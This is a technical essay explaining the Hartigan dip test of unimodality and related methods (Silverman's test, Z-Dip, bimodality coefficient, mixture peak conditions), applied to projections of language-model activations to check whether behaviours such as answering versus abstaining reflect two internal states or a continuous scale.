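# The dip test as a detector of hidden behavioural modes in neural network activations

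## What a hidden behavioural mode would look like in a model's activations

The dip test, which J. A. Hartigan and P. M. Hartigan published in 1985, is a statistical test of whether a sample of numbers could have come from a distribution with a single peak. Counting peaks matters in many sciences. *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass* (Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal, 2016) mentions the silica content of meteorites, household incomes, the body sizes of endangered fish and the speeds at which galaxies recede. In each case, a second peak might mean that the measurements come from two kinds of thing.

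Researchers have begun to use the dip test on language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, to look for behavioural modes, meaning a small number of distinct ways in which a model acts. Some modes are obvious from the output. Others, called hidden modes, may exist inside the network before any output shows them. Whether a model has two internal states or one sliding scale matters for monitoring, because someone watching the model's internals can set an alarm threshold in the gap between two states, while any threshold on a sliding scale is a judgement call.

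In an experiment in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a model first answers a multiple-choice question, for example with "B". In a second step, it gets its own answer back and either commits to it, so that a user sees "B", or abstains, so that the user sees "I don't know". Kumaran borrowed this design from studies in which a rodent makes a choice and then either waits for its reward or gives up. Right after the "B", the text doesn't show whether the model will commit or abstain, but the network's activations might. They could encode a level of confidence that varies smoothly from question to question, with a cut-off below which the model abstains. Or they could work more like a switch, with most questions producing either a committed or an uncommitted state and few falling in between.

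### From a network to one column of numbers

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token's position. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each position has a running total that starts as the token's original encoding. Each layer reads from this total and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream.

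Gemma 4 31B, one of the models in Kumaran's experiment, is an open model from Google with 60 layers and a width of 5,376, according to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. Each activation is therefore a list of 5,376 numbers. Recording one activation just after the answer to each of 2,000 questions gives a table of 2,000 rows and 5,376 columns.

Researchers look along directions instead of checking the columns one at a time, because no single column is especially likely to be meaningful. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. A direction is a fixed vector with as many entries as the activation. The projection of an activation onto it is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

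A toy network with three-number activations shows the arithmetic. Let the direction be v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. One question leaves the activation (3, −2, 5) and another leaves (2, 6, 0). The projections are

3 × 0.6 + (−2) × 0 + 5 × 0.8 = 5.8

2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2

The second entry differs the most between the two activations, but it has no effect on the result because projection discards everything that does not lie along the direction. Two states that differ only in the discarded part will have identical projections.

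Researchers expect a single direction to be informative because they assume the linear representation hypothesis. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the idea that many human-interpretable concepts, such as sentiment, grammatical number or harmfulness, correspond to approximately linear directions in the residual stream, so that an activation's projection onto a direction measures how strongly the concept is present. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) object that the usual statement of the hypothesis leaves out the activation's length. Doubling every entry of an activation doubles its projection without changing its direction. In Pythia-410M, a small model, they found that changing only the lengths of activations reduced accuracy on subject–verb agreement by 20.4 percentage points,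 compared with 1.6 points for rotations that moved the activations equally far. A spread of projections can therefore come partly from differences in length.

Most directions come from labelled examples. The simplest method, the difference of means, takes the average activation over the questions on which the model committed and subtracts the average over those on which it abstained. If these averages in the toy network were (4, 1, 5) and (1, 1, 1), the difference would be (3, 0, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, would give the v used above.

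A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations. It is usually a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the model will commit as σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation, w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels, and w then serves as a direction. This direction can differ from the difference of means because it depends on how individual cases scatter around the averages, as well as on the averages themselves.

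Principal component analysis needs no labels to find the first principal component, the direction along which the data vary most. The sign of this direction is arbitrary, as *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) notes, so researchers need a few labelled cases to tell which end is which. The sign doesn't affect the number of peaks. A worse problem is that the largest variation may be unrelated to the behaviour in question. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the direction that a probe had learned for telling true statements from false ones captured 1.01% of the variance on one task, while the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it captured 32.56%. Anyone who looked only along the first component could easily miss a clean split between true and false statements.

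One can also pick a direction by hand. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) takes the direction from the model's output weights, where each token has a vector that promotes that token. For the running example, one might take the vectors for the words of "I don't know" and subtract those for the answer letters.

### Densities, peaks and mixtures

Projection turns each of the 2,000 questions into a number on a line. A density is a curve that shows how such numbers are distributed. The area under it between two points is the share of cases that fall between them. Statisticians call a peak, or local maximum, of the density a mode, which is different from a behavioural mode. A density is unimodal if it rises to one peak and then falls. Flat stretches are allowed, so even a level plateau counts.

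The distribution function holds the same information in another form. For each value x, it gives the share of cases at or below x, so it climbs from 0 to 1, steeply where the density is high and slowly where it is low. Two peaks in the density produce two steep climbs with a gentler slope between them. We can draw this function directly from the data, without choosing any settings, as a staircase that rises by 1/2,000 at each observed value. The dip test measures how far this staircase lies from the nearest distribution function whose density has a single peak.

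A mixture is a distribution in which each case comes from one of several component distributions. Suppose that the model ends up committed on 80% of questions and uncommitted on 20%. The density of the whole is then

f(x) = 0.8 · f_commit(x) + 0.2 · f_abstain(x)

The 20% is the minor weight, the share of cases in the smaller group. The other number that matters is the separation, which is the distance between the two group means divided by the standard deviation within a group. The toy averages project to 6.4 and 1.4, so they are 5 apart. If each group is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the separation is 5 and the density has two obvious peaks. If the standard deviation is 5, the separation is 1 and the curves overlap so much that the density has only one peak.

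A mixture of two groups need not have two peaks. Adult men and women differ in average height, for example, but their combined height distribution has one peak. Biologists face the same difficulty when they sort cells into types. *An unsupervised map of excitatory neuron dendritic morphology*, a study of neuron shapes in the mouse visual cortex, uses a toy mixture of two bell curves to argue that when the components overlap enough to leave one peak, describing the data as two types is no longer useful. The paper calls the distinction between that case and a clean split "a matter of degree".

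### What common clustering methods require

Using a clustering algorithm to check whether the projections fall into two groups usually means specifying part of the answer in advance, such as the number of groups.

K-means requires the user to choose the number of clusters. It places that many centres, assigns each case to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. A user who asks for two clusters gets two, even if no gap separates them. If the projections came from a single bell curve, k-means would still split them somewhere near the middle.

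DBSCAN treats clusters as dense regions separated by sparse ones. The user defines "dense" by setting a distance, eps, and the number of neighbours, min_samples, that a case must have within that distance. *Clustering*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, warns that eps usually cannot be left at its default value. If eps is too small, the algorithm labels most cases as noise, and if it is too large, neighbouring clusters merge until the whole dataset is one cluster. This is a problem when looking for two states, because the choice of eps can itself produce two clusters. HDBSCAN, a later variant, runs through all values of eps but still needs a minimum number of neighbours.

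A kernel density estimate is a smooth curve made by placing a small bump on every observation and adding up the bumps. The number of peaks in the curve can depend on the width of the bumps, called the bandwidth. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues illustrate this with the thickness of 485 Mexican stamps from the 1872 Hidalgo issue, which was printed on a mixture of papers. The smallest bandwidth that gives no more than four peaks is about 0.0028, and the smallest that gives no more than seven is about 0.0015, so a collector could argue from the same stamps for either four or seven types of paper.

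One can fit a single bell curve and a mixture of two, then compare them by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that weighs fit against the number of parameters. But two bell curves may fit a lopsided hump so much better than one that BIC favours two components, even though the hump has only one peak.

Judging by eye whether a distribution has two peaks is unreliable. Han and colleagues divided the highly connected proteins in protein networks into two classes, partly because a plot seemed to show two peaks. *Still Stratus Not Altocumulus*, a critique of that work, reported 181 formal tests against a single peak, over many datasets. Only two were significant at the 5% level, whereas chance alone should have produced about nine if the datasets were independent.

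The dip test is appealing mainly because it requires no number of clusters, bandwidth or distance threshold. However, it tests only whether a single column of numbers has one peak or more than one, and it does not assign cases to groups. The user must still choose a significance level and the direction that produces the column, and the choice of direction matters far more.

### Three claims about two states

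Suppose the test rejects a single peak for the answer-or-abstain projections. It is tempting to conclude that the model has a committed state and an uncommitted one and acts on whichever it is in. That runs together three claims:

1. The peak claim: the projection has more than one peak.
2. The group claim: the cases come from separate groups.
3. The control claim: the model computes with two states that govern its behaviour.

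The dip test directly tests only the peak claim. That claim can be true without the group claim if confidence varies smoothly across questions but a steep S-shaped function in the network pushes cases of one kind towards both ends of the range. Two real groups may also fail to produce separate peaks if the committed and uncommitted cases overlap heavily, or if abstentions are so rare that they blend into the tail of the larger group. Even when both claims are true, the control claim can be false, because the projection may pick up a difference between groups of questions that doesn't affect whether the model abstains.

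Differences in prompt style can also separate a model's activations into groups. Karlekar and colleagues look for a direction that marks harmful requests, using some prompts that are blunt and others that hide the request in role-play or a hypothetical. They point out that a direction fitted to the pooled prompts partly captures this difference in style. Two peaks along that direction could therefore reflect two real groups of prompts that differ in phrasing, rather than a hidden behavioural mode.

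Testing the control claim requires an intervention, which usually replaces an activation's projection with a chosen value and leaves the rest alone: h′ = h + (α′ − α)v, where α is the old projection and α′ the new one. In the toy network, moving the first question from 5.8 down to the abstaining average of 1.4 turns (3, −2, 5) into (0.36, −2, 1.48). If the model now abstains where it would have committed, the direction has some influence on the behaviour. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality, and found that pushing activations along a direction tended to work more reliably where the two kinds of example lay further apart along it. A successful push would not establish that there are two states, because pushing can also change a behaviour that varies continuously.

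Behaviour alone cannot show whether a model's internal state is continuous or split into two modes, since a model with two permitted outputs will show two behaviours in either case. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model Gemma 3 27B abstained on 27.2% of questions, and each rise of 0.1 in its confidence cut the odds of abstaining by about 43%. A continuous state with a somewhat noisy cut-off would produce that pattern, and so would two separate states if higher confidence made the state committed to answering more frequent.

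Neuroscientists have put the same pair of hypotheses into formal models. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) describes a test by Sergent and colleagues in which people heard sounds at several levels while electrodes recorded their brain activity. A linear decoder reduced each trial to one number per 30-millisecond window, much as a projection does. The graded model has one bell-shaped state whose average rises with the sound level. The two-state model has a low state and a high state, and the sound level changes only how often each occurs. For sessions in which the listeners had an active task, the two-state model ranked highest after about 250 milliseconds. Both models let the average rise smoothly with the sound level, so the averages alone could hardly have distinguished them. But at a middling level, the distribution of trial values should have one hump in the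 middle under the graded model, and two humps under the two-state model if the states lie far enough apart.

Those experimenters controlled the sound level, but someone using a benchmark doesn't have the same control over difficulty. If half the questions are trivial and half are impossible, the results could show two peaks even if the model's confidence varies continuously.

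## How the dip test works

If a density has one peak, its distribution function is shaped like a stretched-out S. The function gets steeper as the density rises towards the peak, so it is convex there. After the peak, the density falls and the function levels off, which makes it concave. A second peak adds a second steep section, so the function no longer has a single S shape.

Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, turned this into a number. Let F be the distribution function of the data, which for a sample is the staircase. The dip is

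D(F) = inf_G sup_x |F(x) − G(x)|

where G runs over all unimodal distribution functions. For any one G, the supremum (sup) is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. The infimum (inf) is the smallest that this largest gap can get as G varies. If the dip is 0.1, every single-peaked distribution misstates the share of cases below some value by at least ten percentage points.

Because the gap is vertical, stretching or shifting the horizontal axis leaves the dip unchanged. The projections therefore don't need to be standardised first, and the length of the direction vector doesn't matter. Nonlinear transformations can change the dip. For example, turning a probe's scores into probabilities with σ can create a second peak or remove one, so the test may give different results for the raw scores and the probabilities.

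### Finding the closest single-peaked curve

No computer can try every G, so the test uses two helper curves instead. The greatest convex minorant is the highest convex curve that never rises above F. It is a chain of straight segments that get steeper from left to right, like a string pulled tight underneath the staircase. The least concave majorant is the lowest concave curve that never drops below F, like a string pulled tight over the top. Greene, Finak and Gottardo (2018), in *Selective Clustering Annotated using Modes of Projections*, point out that both curves take little computation and have no settings to tune.

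Where G has to be convex, the minorant has the right shape, but all of its error is on one side because it never goes above F. Raising it by half of its largest gap from F splits the error evenly between above and below. The MIT course notes *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic* (2015) prove that no convex curve can do better. Where G has to be concave, lowering the majorant by half of its largest gap from F is best for the same reason.

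The remaining problem is where the convex part should end and the concave part begin. Hartigan (1985), in *Computation of the Dip Statistic to Test for Unimodality*, published an algorithm that narrows this down:

1. Sort the projections. Treat the whole range, from smallest to largest, as the interval that might hold the peak, and set a running record to zero.
2. Draw the minorant and the majorant of the staircase on that interval.
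3. Find the place where the two curves are furthest apart. If the distance there is no larger than the record, stop.
4. Otherwise, shrink the interval to the stretch around that place. The new left end is a point where the minorant touches the staircase, and the new right end is a point where the majorant touches it.
5. On the piece lost at the left, G will have to be convex, so measure the largest gap between the staircase and the minorant there. On the piece lost at the right, measure the largest gap between the staircase and the majorant. If either gap exceeds the record, it becomes the new record. Go back to step 2.

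The dip is half of the final record.

Bauer, Leiber and colleagues (2023) note in *Extension of the Dip-test Repertoire* that the dip test's running time on sorted data grows in proportion to the number of cases. Sorting the data takes longer than running the algorithm itself. Both times are negligible for 2,000 projections, but speed matters for clustering algorithms that run the test thousands of times.

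Old copies of the dip test code may contain bugs. Mechler (2002), in *HartigansDipTest*, translated the original Fortran code and found that it looped endlessly on perfectly unimodal input. Mächler, in *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations*, the documentation of the standard R package, mentions several important bug fixes up to 2003, after which some simulated probabilities changed considerably.

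### A worked example

For example, two groups of equal size might be spread evenly, one from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 + g to 2 + g, with an empty gap of width g between them. When g = 2, F rises from 0 to 1/2 between x = 0 and x = 1, stays flat until x = 3, and reaches 1 at x = 4.

The minorant runs straight from (0, 0) to (3, 1/2) and then to (4, 1). The majorant runs straight from (0, 0) to (1, 1/2) and then to (4, 1). At x = 1 the majorant is at 1/2 and the minorant at 1/6. This gap of 1/3 is the largest between them, and it stays constant until x = 3.

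The distance is largest along the whole stretch, so the algorithm can use x = 1, which shrinks the interval to the first block, from 0 to 1. To the right of that block, the largest gap between F and the majorant is at x = 3, where the majorant is 5/6 and F is 1/2, so the record becomes 1/3. Inside the first block, F is a straight line and both helper curves coincide with it. The distance between them is therefore zero, and the algorithm stops. The dip is half of 1/3, which is 1/6.

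For a general gap the same steps give

D = g / (4(1 + g))

The dip is 0 when the blocks touch, 0.023 at g = 0.1, 0.125 at g = 1 and 1/6 at g = 2. It approaches 1/4 as the gap grows.

One can check the answer without the algorithm. At g = 2, the distribution function of a uniform distribution from −1 to 5 stays within 1/6 of F. To show that no unimodal G does better, suppose a unimodal G stays within h of F everywhere. F climbs by 1/2 across each block, which has width 1, so G must climb by at least 1/2 − 2h there. F is flat across the gap, which has width g, so G climbs by at most 2h there. A unimodal density cannot have a lower average in the gap than in both blocks, so 2h/g ≥ 1/2 − 2h, which rearranges to h ≥ g/(4(1 + g)), or 1/6 at g = 2.

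In 1991, Müller and Sawitzki derived an equivalent statistic from a quantity called excess mass. For a given density λ, the excess mass of an interval is the share of cases in it minus λ times its length, so only intervals denser than λ have positive excess mass. The statistic is the largest difference, over all values of λ, between the highest total excess mass of two separate intervals and the highest excess mass of one. In the example with g = 2, the difference is largest at λ = 1/6. The two blocks together then have an excess mass of 1 − 2/6 = 2/3, while a single interval has at most 1/3, whether it covers one block or everything. The difference is 1/3, which is twice the dip. The two statistics always have this ratio, and Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues use it to compute one from the other.

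### How large a dip can be

The Hartigans stated, and the MIT notes prove in full, that no distribution has a dip above 1/4. The smallest possible dip for a sample of n different values is 1/(2n), because the staircase jumps by 1/n at each case and a smooth curve can do no better than pass through the middle of the jump. With three cases the dip is always 1/6, so the test needs at least four.

A tighter limit applies when one group is much smaller than the other. Let w be the minor weight, A the distribution function of the larger group and B that of the smaller one, so that

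F(x) = (1 − w)·A(x) + w·B(x)

Suppose that A is unimodal. To build a G that is close to F, keep the larger group as it is and replace the smaller one by two uniform pieces. One piece, with mass w/2, extends to the left from the peak of A. The other, also with mass w/2, extends equally far to the right. Make both so wide and thin that hardly any of their mass lies where the data are. Adding the same small height on both sides of the peak cannot create a second peak, so G is unimodal. Over the range of the data, G has already picked up nearly all of the left piece and almost nothing of the right one. This gives

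G(x) ≈ (1 − w)·A(x) + w/2

F(x) − G(x) ≈ w·(B(x) − 1/2)

B(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the gap is at most w/2. Beyond the data, the thin pieces leave a gap of at most w/2 as well. Widening them makes the approximation as close as one likes, so

D(F) ≤ w/2

The argument holds whatever the smaller group's shape or its distance from the larger group. MIT's *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic* (2012), an earlier version of the course notes, uses the same wide, thin pieces to prove the general limit of 1/4. The bound is the best possible, because the dip is exactly w/2 when every case in the larger group has one value and every case in the smaller group has another.

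If a language model abstains on 20% of questions, the dip cannot exceed 0.10, however cleanly the abstentions separate from the rest. For a behaviour that occurs in 1% of cases, the limit is 0.005. In a sample, small irregularities in the larger group's empirical distribution function can raise the dip slightly above these limits.

Repeated values can inflate the dip. A unimodal G may jump only at its peak, so it can match the jump in the data at one repeated value, but at any other it must be off by at least half the jump. The dip is therefore at least half the share of the second most common value. If a model reports its confidence in round numbers, with 30% of answers at "90" and 25% at "80", the dip is at least 0.125 whatever the shape of the underlying distribution. Projections of activations rarely repeat exactly, but anyone who tests reported confidence has to handle ties. Greene and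 colleagues replace tied values with random draws from the interval between the neighbouring values before they run the test.

### From a dip to a p-value

Even a sample from a single-peaked distribution has a dip above zero, so the test compares the observed dip with the dips that chance would produce. Those depend on the distribution, and there are infinitely many single-peaked ones. Hartigan and Hartigan chose the uniform distribution to represent them all because they considered it the hardest to distinguish from distributions with several peaks.

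A uniform density is flat, so even a small drop in the middle would give it two peaks. If slightly fewer cases than expected land there, the sample has a shallow valley. On the side of a bell curve, the same shortfall only makes the slope a little gentler.

The theoretical support for using the uniform distribution is less clear. Hartigan and Hartigan call it the least favourable distribution for large samples in their abstract. The MIT notes treat this as a conjecture, and Mächler writes that the Hartigans showed it to be "not quite" the least favourable. A nominal 5% test may therefore reject slightly more than 5% of the time for some unusual unimodal distributions. For the usual bell-like shapes, it rejects far less than 5% of the time.

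The dip test uses the uniform distribution only to calibrate the result after computing the dip, not to define the dip itself, although descriptions sometimes confuse these roles. *Quantifying Polarization* (2025), a comparison of measures of political division, describes the statistic as the gap between the data and the best-fitting uniform distribution. Under that definition, a large sample from a bell curve would score high, but its dip is close to zero.

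The p-value is the probability that a uniform sample of the same size has a dip at least as large as the observed one. It can be estimated by simulating thousands of uniform samples and counting how many have a dip that large, but looking it up in a table is quicker. The 1985 table came from 9,999 simulated samples for each sample size. MIT's *Comments on the Unadjusted Dip Test Quantile Table* (2012) describes its successor in the R package, which used 1,000,001 per size, enough to estimate a p-value of 0.05 to within about 0.0004. For sizes between those in the table, the software interpolates √n·D, because its distribution for uniform samples approaches a fixed limit as n grows. On a dataset of waiting times between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, Mächler got a p-value of 0.0021 from 10,000 simulated samples and 0.0018 from the table.

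Bauer and colleagues replaced the table with a formula. They simulated 100,000 uniform samples at each of 63 sizes, up to 150,000 cases, and fitted a curve to the results:

p = 1 − 1 / [0.6·(1 + 1.6y)^0.625 + 0.4·(1 + 0.2y)^5]

where y = e^(6.5 − bD) and b = 17.308·√n + 12.049

Measured against simulated p-values, its mean squared error was less than half that of interpolation in the older table. It's also differentiable, so an algorithm can adjust a direction step by step to make the p-value smaller. This is useful for clustering, but the resulting p-value can't be read as an ordinary one, because the direction was chosen to make it small.

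Setting p = 0.05 in the formula and solving for D gives the critical values below. The last column applies the half-minor-weight bound. If the smaller group has less than this share of the cases, the dip can reach the critical value only if sampling noise raises it.

| Cases | Dip at which p = 0.05 | Smallest group that could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.070 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.051 | 10% |
| 500 | 0.024 | 4.7% |
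| 1,000 | 0.017 | 3.4% |
| 2,000 | 0.012 | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.0054 | 1.1% |

For 100 cases, the formula gives a critical value of 0.0470 at the 10% level, and the published table has 0.0471. Maechler's *p-values for the dip test*, a mailing list reply, confirms the table's figure. For samples of a thousand or more, 0.54/√n is a good approximation to the 5% critical value.

In the worked example, a gap of g = 0.1 gives a dip of 0.023. This dip is just below the critical value for 500 cases and nearly twice the critical value for 2,000.

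### Why bell-shaped data almost never fail the test

At its 5% level, the dip test rejects far fewer than 5% of samples from a normal distribution. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025), in *Z-Dip*, drew 280,000 such samples, with sizes from 20 to 5,000. The test rejected 0.3% of those with 50 cases or fewer, and for larger samples the rejection rate was 0.000 to three decimals. If the test were accurate for normal data, its average p-value would be 0.5 at every sample size, but Bauer and colleagues found averages of 0.77 at 50 cases, 0.97 at 2,345 and 1.00 at 100,000.

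In theory, the dip shrinks like 1/√n for uniform samples of size n. It shrinks faster when the density rises to its peak and falls away from it steeply enough, with no flat stretches. As the sample grows, the dip for a bell curve therefore falls further below a cut-off set for uniform data. Greene and colleagues extend the Hartigans' result on this faster shrinkage to distributions with several peaks.

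In a search for behavioural modes, this makes a rejection more convincing than its p-value suggests, and a failure to reject much less informative. For example, an even mixture of two bell curves whose means are 2.5 standard deviations apart has two peaks with a shallow valley between them. Its dip, calculated numerically, is only about 0.0045, which is below the critical value even for 10,000 cases. A non-significant dip test on a few hundred prompts is therefore poor evidence that a model has a single sliding scale rather than separate modes.

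The uniform comparison typically gives "very conservative p-values", so *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) adopts a remedy that Cheng and Hall proposed in 1998. For a smooth density with one peak, the large-sample behaviour of the dip depends on a single constant, determined by the density's height and curvature at the peak. Cheng and Hall's method estimates this constant from the data and simulates from a known distribution with the same constant. However, estimating the curvature requires smoothing, and therefore a bandwidth, which the dip test was meant to avoid.

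### Very large samples and the Z-Dip

Recording activations takes little compute, so a study can easily include 100,000 cases. At that sample size the critical value is about 0.0017, and a group that makes up one in 300 cases can be enough to push the dip statistic above it.

The dip test's null hypothesis is exactly one peak, so a big enough sample will expose any second peak, however trivial. Di Martino and colleagues illustrate this with two nearly identical-looking samples that both have a negligible bump to one side. The test passes the one with 1,000 cases and rejects the one with 100,000. Both results are statistically reasonable, but the rejection doesn't show whether the bump matters. In a language model, a few hundred prompts with unusual formatting could produce such a bump. The simulations don't support Di Martino and colleagues' further claim that, in large samples, slight skewness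 or noise is enough for the test to reject distributions "that are in fact unimodal". Their own normal samples became less likely to fail the test as they grew, and in Bauer and colleagues' experiments, a lopsided but single-peaked t-distribution had an average p-value of 1.00 at 100,000 cases.

Their proposal, the Z-Dip, expresses the dip in standard deviations from what uniform data would give:

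Z = (D − μ_n) / σ_n

Here μ_n and σ_n are the mean and standard deviation of the dip in uniform samples of size n. Di Martino and colleagues estimated them from 20,000 simulated samples at each of 183 sizes, from 4 to 72,000. A single cut-off of Z = 1.85 replaces the separate 5% critical values for all sizes from 20 upward. The Z-Dip and the ordinary test disagreed on 110 of 1,120,000 simulated samples, and they agreed on 99.9% of 88,528 real distributions of YouTube users' political leanings.

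This shows that the Z-Dip is the same test on another scale, which is useful for screening thousands of columns. It doesn't show that the test is good at finding groups, because almost any method would separate the groups in these simulations. The means are eight standard deviations apart in the mixture labelled "weak bimodal" and twelve apart in the "strong" one.

A Z-Dip depends on sample size as well as on how two-peaked the distribution is, although Di Martino and colleagues present it as comparable across sample sizes. Their strong mixture had an average score of 7.5 in samples of 20 to 50 and 87 in samples above 1,000, all from the same distribution. When a distribution has two peaks, the Z-Dip grows like the square root of the sample size, while the raw dip converges to a fixed value. The raw dip is therefore better for comparing two models tested on different numbers of prompts, provided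 both samples are large.

For very large samples they suggest averaging the Z-Dip over random subsets, and show that the average over 30 subsets of 100 cases stays stable for datasets from 150 to 72,000 cases. This keeps the test from flagging trivial ripples, but it also makes it miss rare modes, which someone monitoring a model may be looking for. With 100 cases the critical dip is 0.051, so a group with less than about a tenth of the cases will hardly ever be detected. One of their test distributions has a second group with a weight of 2.5%, whose dip can be at most 0.0125. The average also varies much less than a single score. If the subsets barely overlap, its standard deviation on flat data is about 0.18 instead of 1, so flat data would almost never reach the threshold of 1.85, and the procedure is far stricter than a 5% test. A simpler solution is to report the raw dip next to the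 p-value and decide in advance how large a dip matters.

### Silverman's test and the bimodality coefficient

Silverman's test, from 1981, starts from a kernel density estimate, but instead of fixing the bandwidth in advance, it measures how much smoothing the data need before only one peak is left. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *critband*, define this critical bandwidth as

h_crit = inf{h > 0 : the estimate with bandwidth h has at most one peak}

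A large critical bandwidth means that the second peak disappears only under heavy smoothing. To get a p-value, one draws new samples from the smoothed, single-peaked curve at h_crit and finds the fraction whose critical bandwidth is at least as large as the original. This comparison distribution resembles the data, whereas the dip test always uses a uniform one. The same method can test for two peaks against more than two, which the ordinary dip test cannot do.

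Silverman's test is sensitive to outliers in the tails. A single case far from the others forms its own bump, and removing that bump can take a lot of smoothing. Hall and York's 2001 version therefore counts peaks only inside a chosen interval. A single outlier barely affects the dip, because moving one of n cases changes the empirical distribution function by at most 1/n and the dip by no more than that.

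Silverman's test can also miss shallow valleys. Zhang and Wang ran an R implementation on two even mixtures of bell curves, each with 600 cases and means 2.5 standard deviations apart, and got p-values of 0.251 and 0.055. Both mixtures have two peaks, because two equally large bell curves with the same spread produce two whenever their means are more than two standard deviations apart. Zhang and Wang nevertheless count both results as correct failures to reject. BIC chose two components each time.

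Counting peaks at an automatically chosen bandwidth is worse. On an 80–20 mixture of 500 cases, the R function reported 772 peaks. Zhang and Wang attribute this to too little smoothing, but that cannot fully explain the count. A curve made of 500 equal bell-shaped bumps has at most 500 peaks, so at least some of the 772 must be numerical artefacts.

The bimodality coefficient needs neither smoothing nor simulation:

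BC = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

Skewness measures lopsidedness, and kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution, measures how heavy the tails are. The bimodality coefficient, which combines the two, is 1/3 for a normal distribution, 5/9 (about 0.556) for a uniform one and 1 when every case has one of two values. The usual rule treats anything above 5/9 as a sign of two peaks. But the formula doesn't measure peaks directly, and lopsidedness alone can raise the coefficient above 5/9. An exponential distribution, which falls steadily from its starting point, has a coefficient of exactly 5/9. A gamma distribution with shape parameter 0.5, which also has only one peak but a longer tail, has a coefficient of 0.6. If a model is highly confident on most questions and its confidence on the rest trails off in a long tail, the coefficient may well indicate two states where the dip test finds no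 sign of a second peak.

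## What a rejected test does and does not say about separate groups

The number of peaks in a distribution can differ from the number of groups behind it. In *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures*, Ray and Lindsay (2005) fitted a mixture of three bell-shaped components to four measurements of Egyptian skulls, with one component for each period (around 4000, 3300 and 1850 BC). The resulting density had a single peak. The same exercise with three species of iris gave three peaks. The choice of cases or scale can also make a continuum show two peaks.

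### When two groups produce two peaks

Suppose that two equally large groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −a and a. The midpoint of their combined density is either the top of a single peak or the bottom of a valley. *Analysis of the maximal posterior partition* (2016) shows that it is a valley when a is greater than 1, so the density has two peaks only when the centres are more than 2 apart.

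A smaller group has to stand out against the sloping tail of a larger one, so it needs to be further away. Let the smaller group, with weight w, be the one centred at a. The slope of the density is zero wherever

(1 − w)·(x + a)·e^(−(x + a)²/2) = w·(a − x)·e^(−(x − a)²/2)

Dividing and taking logarithms gives

log((1 − w)/w) = 2ax + log((a − x)/(a + x))

The left side is a fixed number that depends only on the weights. The right side is a curve running from x = −a to x = a, with slope 2a − 2a/(a² − x²). If a is at most 1, the curve only falls, so it takes each value once and the density has one peak whatever the weights. If a is greater than 1, the curve falls, rises between −s and s, where s = √(a² − 1), and then falls again. It takes the required value three times, giving two peaks and a valley, only if that value lies between its low point at −s and its high point at s. Since (a − s)(a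 + s) = 1, the condition simplifies to

|log(w/(1 − w))| < 2·log(a − s) + 2as

In Kumaran's experiment, Gemma 4 31B abstained on about 15% of questions. For a minor weight of 16%, the left side is 1.658. At a separation of 3, the right side is only 1.429, so the density has one peak. At 3.1 the right side is 1.660, and a second peak has just appeared. The same calculation for other weights gives these thresholds:

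| Share of cases in the smaller group | Separation needed for two peaks |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 |
| 40% | 2.44 |
| 30% | 2.71 |
| 20% | 2.98 |
| 16% | 3.10 |
| 10% | 3.31 |
| 5% | 3.58 |
| 1% | 4.09 |

*Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* (2023) also puts the change at a weight of roughly 0.2 when the separation is 3. It gives a quicker rule that guarantees two peaks if w·e^(d²/8) is at least 1, where w is the weight and d is the separation. The rule is cautious and requires a separation of 3.83 at a weight of 16%, so there may still be two peaks when it isn't met.

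A second peak that has only just appeared is far too small for the dip test to detect. At a separation of 4, a group with 16% of the cases has an obvious peak of its own, and the valley between the two peaks is little more than half as high as that peak. Even so, the dip, calculated numerically, is only about 0.006. The 5% critical value doesn't fall that low until the sample has about 8,000 cases, so with 2,000 cases the test would usually miss these two groups.

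The thresholds in the table above apply only when the two groups are similarly spread out. When the spreads differ, researchers often measure separation in pooled standard deviations, where one pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two variances. Ray and Lindsay's formula for unequal variances implies that if one group's standard deviation is twice the other's, two peaks become possible at a separation of about 1.5 pooled standard deviations, with suitable weights. When the smaller group makes up 16% of such a mixture, two peaks appear at about 2.5 pooled standard deviations if it is the narrower group and about 2.4 if it is the wider one.

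Ray and Lindsay also extend the equal-spread condition to any number of dimensions by measuring the distance between the group averages relative to the scatter within the groups. No projection can increase this distance, and most reduce it. Two groups can therefore be far apart in a model's activation space and still merge into one peak along the direction tested.

### How the choice of prompts can create peaks

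The weights in these formulas describe the dataset, and the researcher often decides what goes into it. If committed and uncommitted activations are 2.5 standard deviations apart, the density has two peaks only when the smaller group makes up more than 38% of the cases. A dataset with equal numbers of commitments and abstentions, which is convenient for training a probe, would therefore produce two peaks, while a natural set of questions with 16% abstentions would produce one, even though the model is the same.

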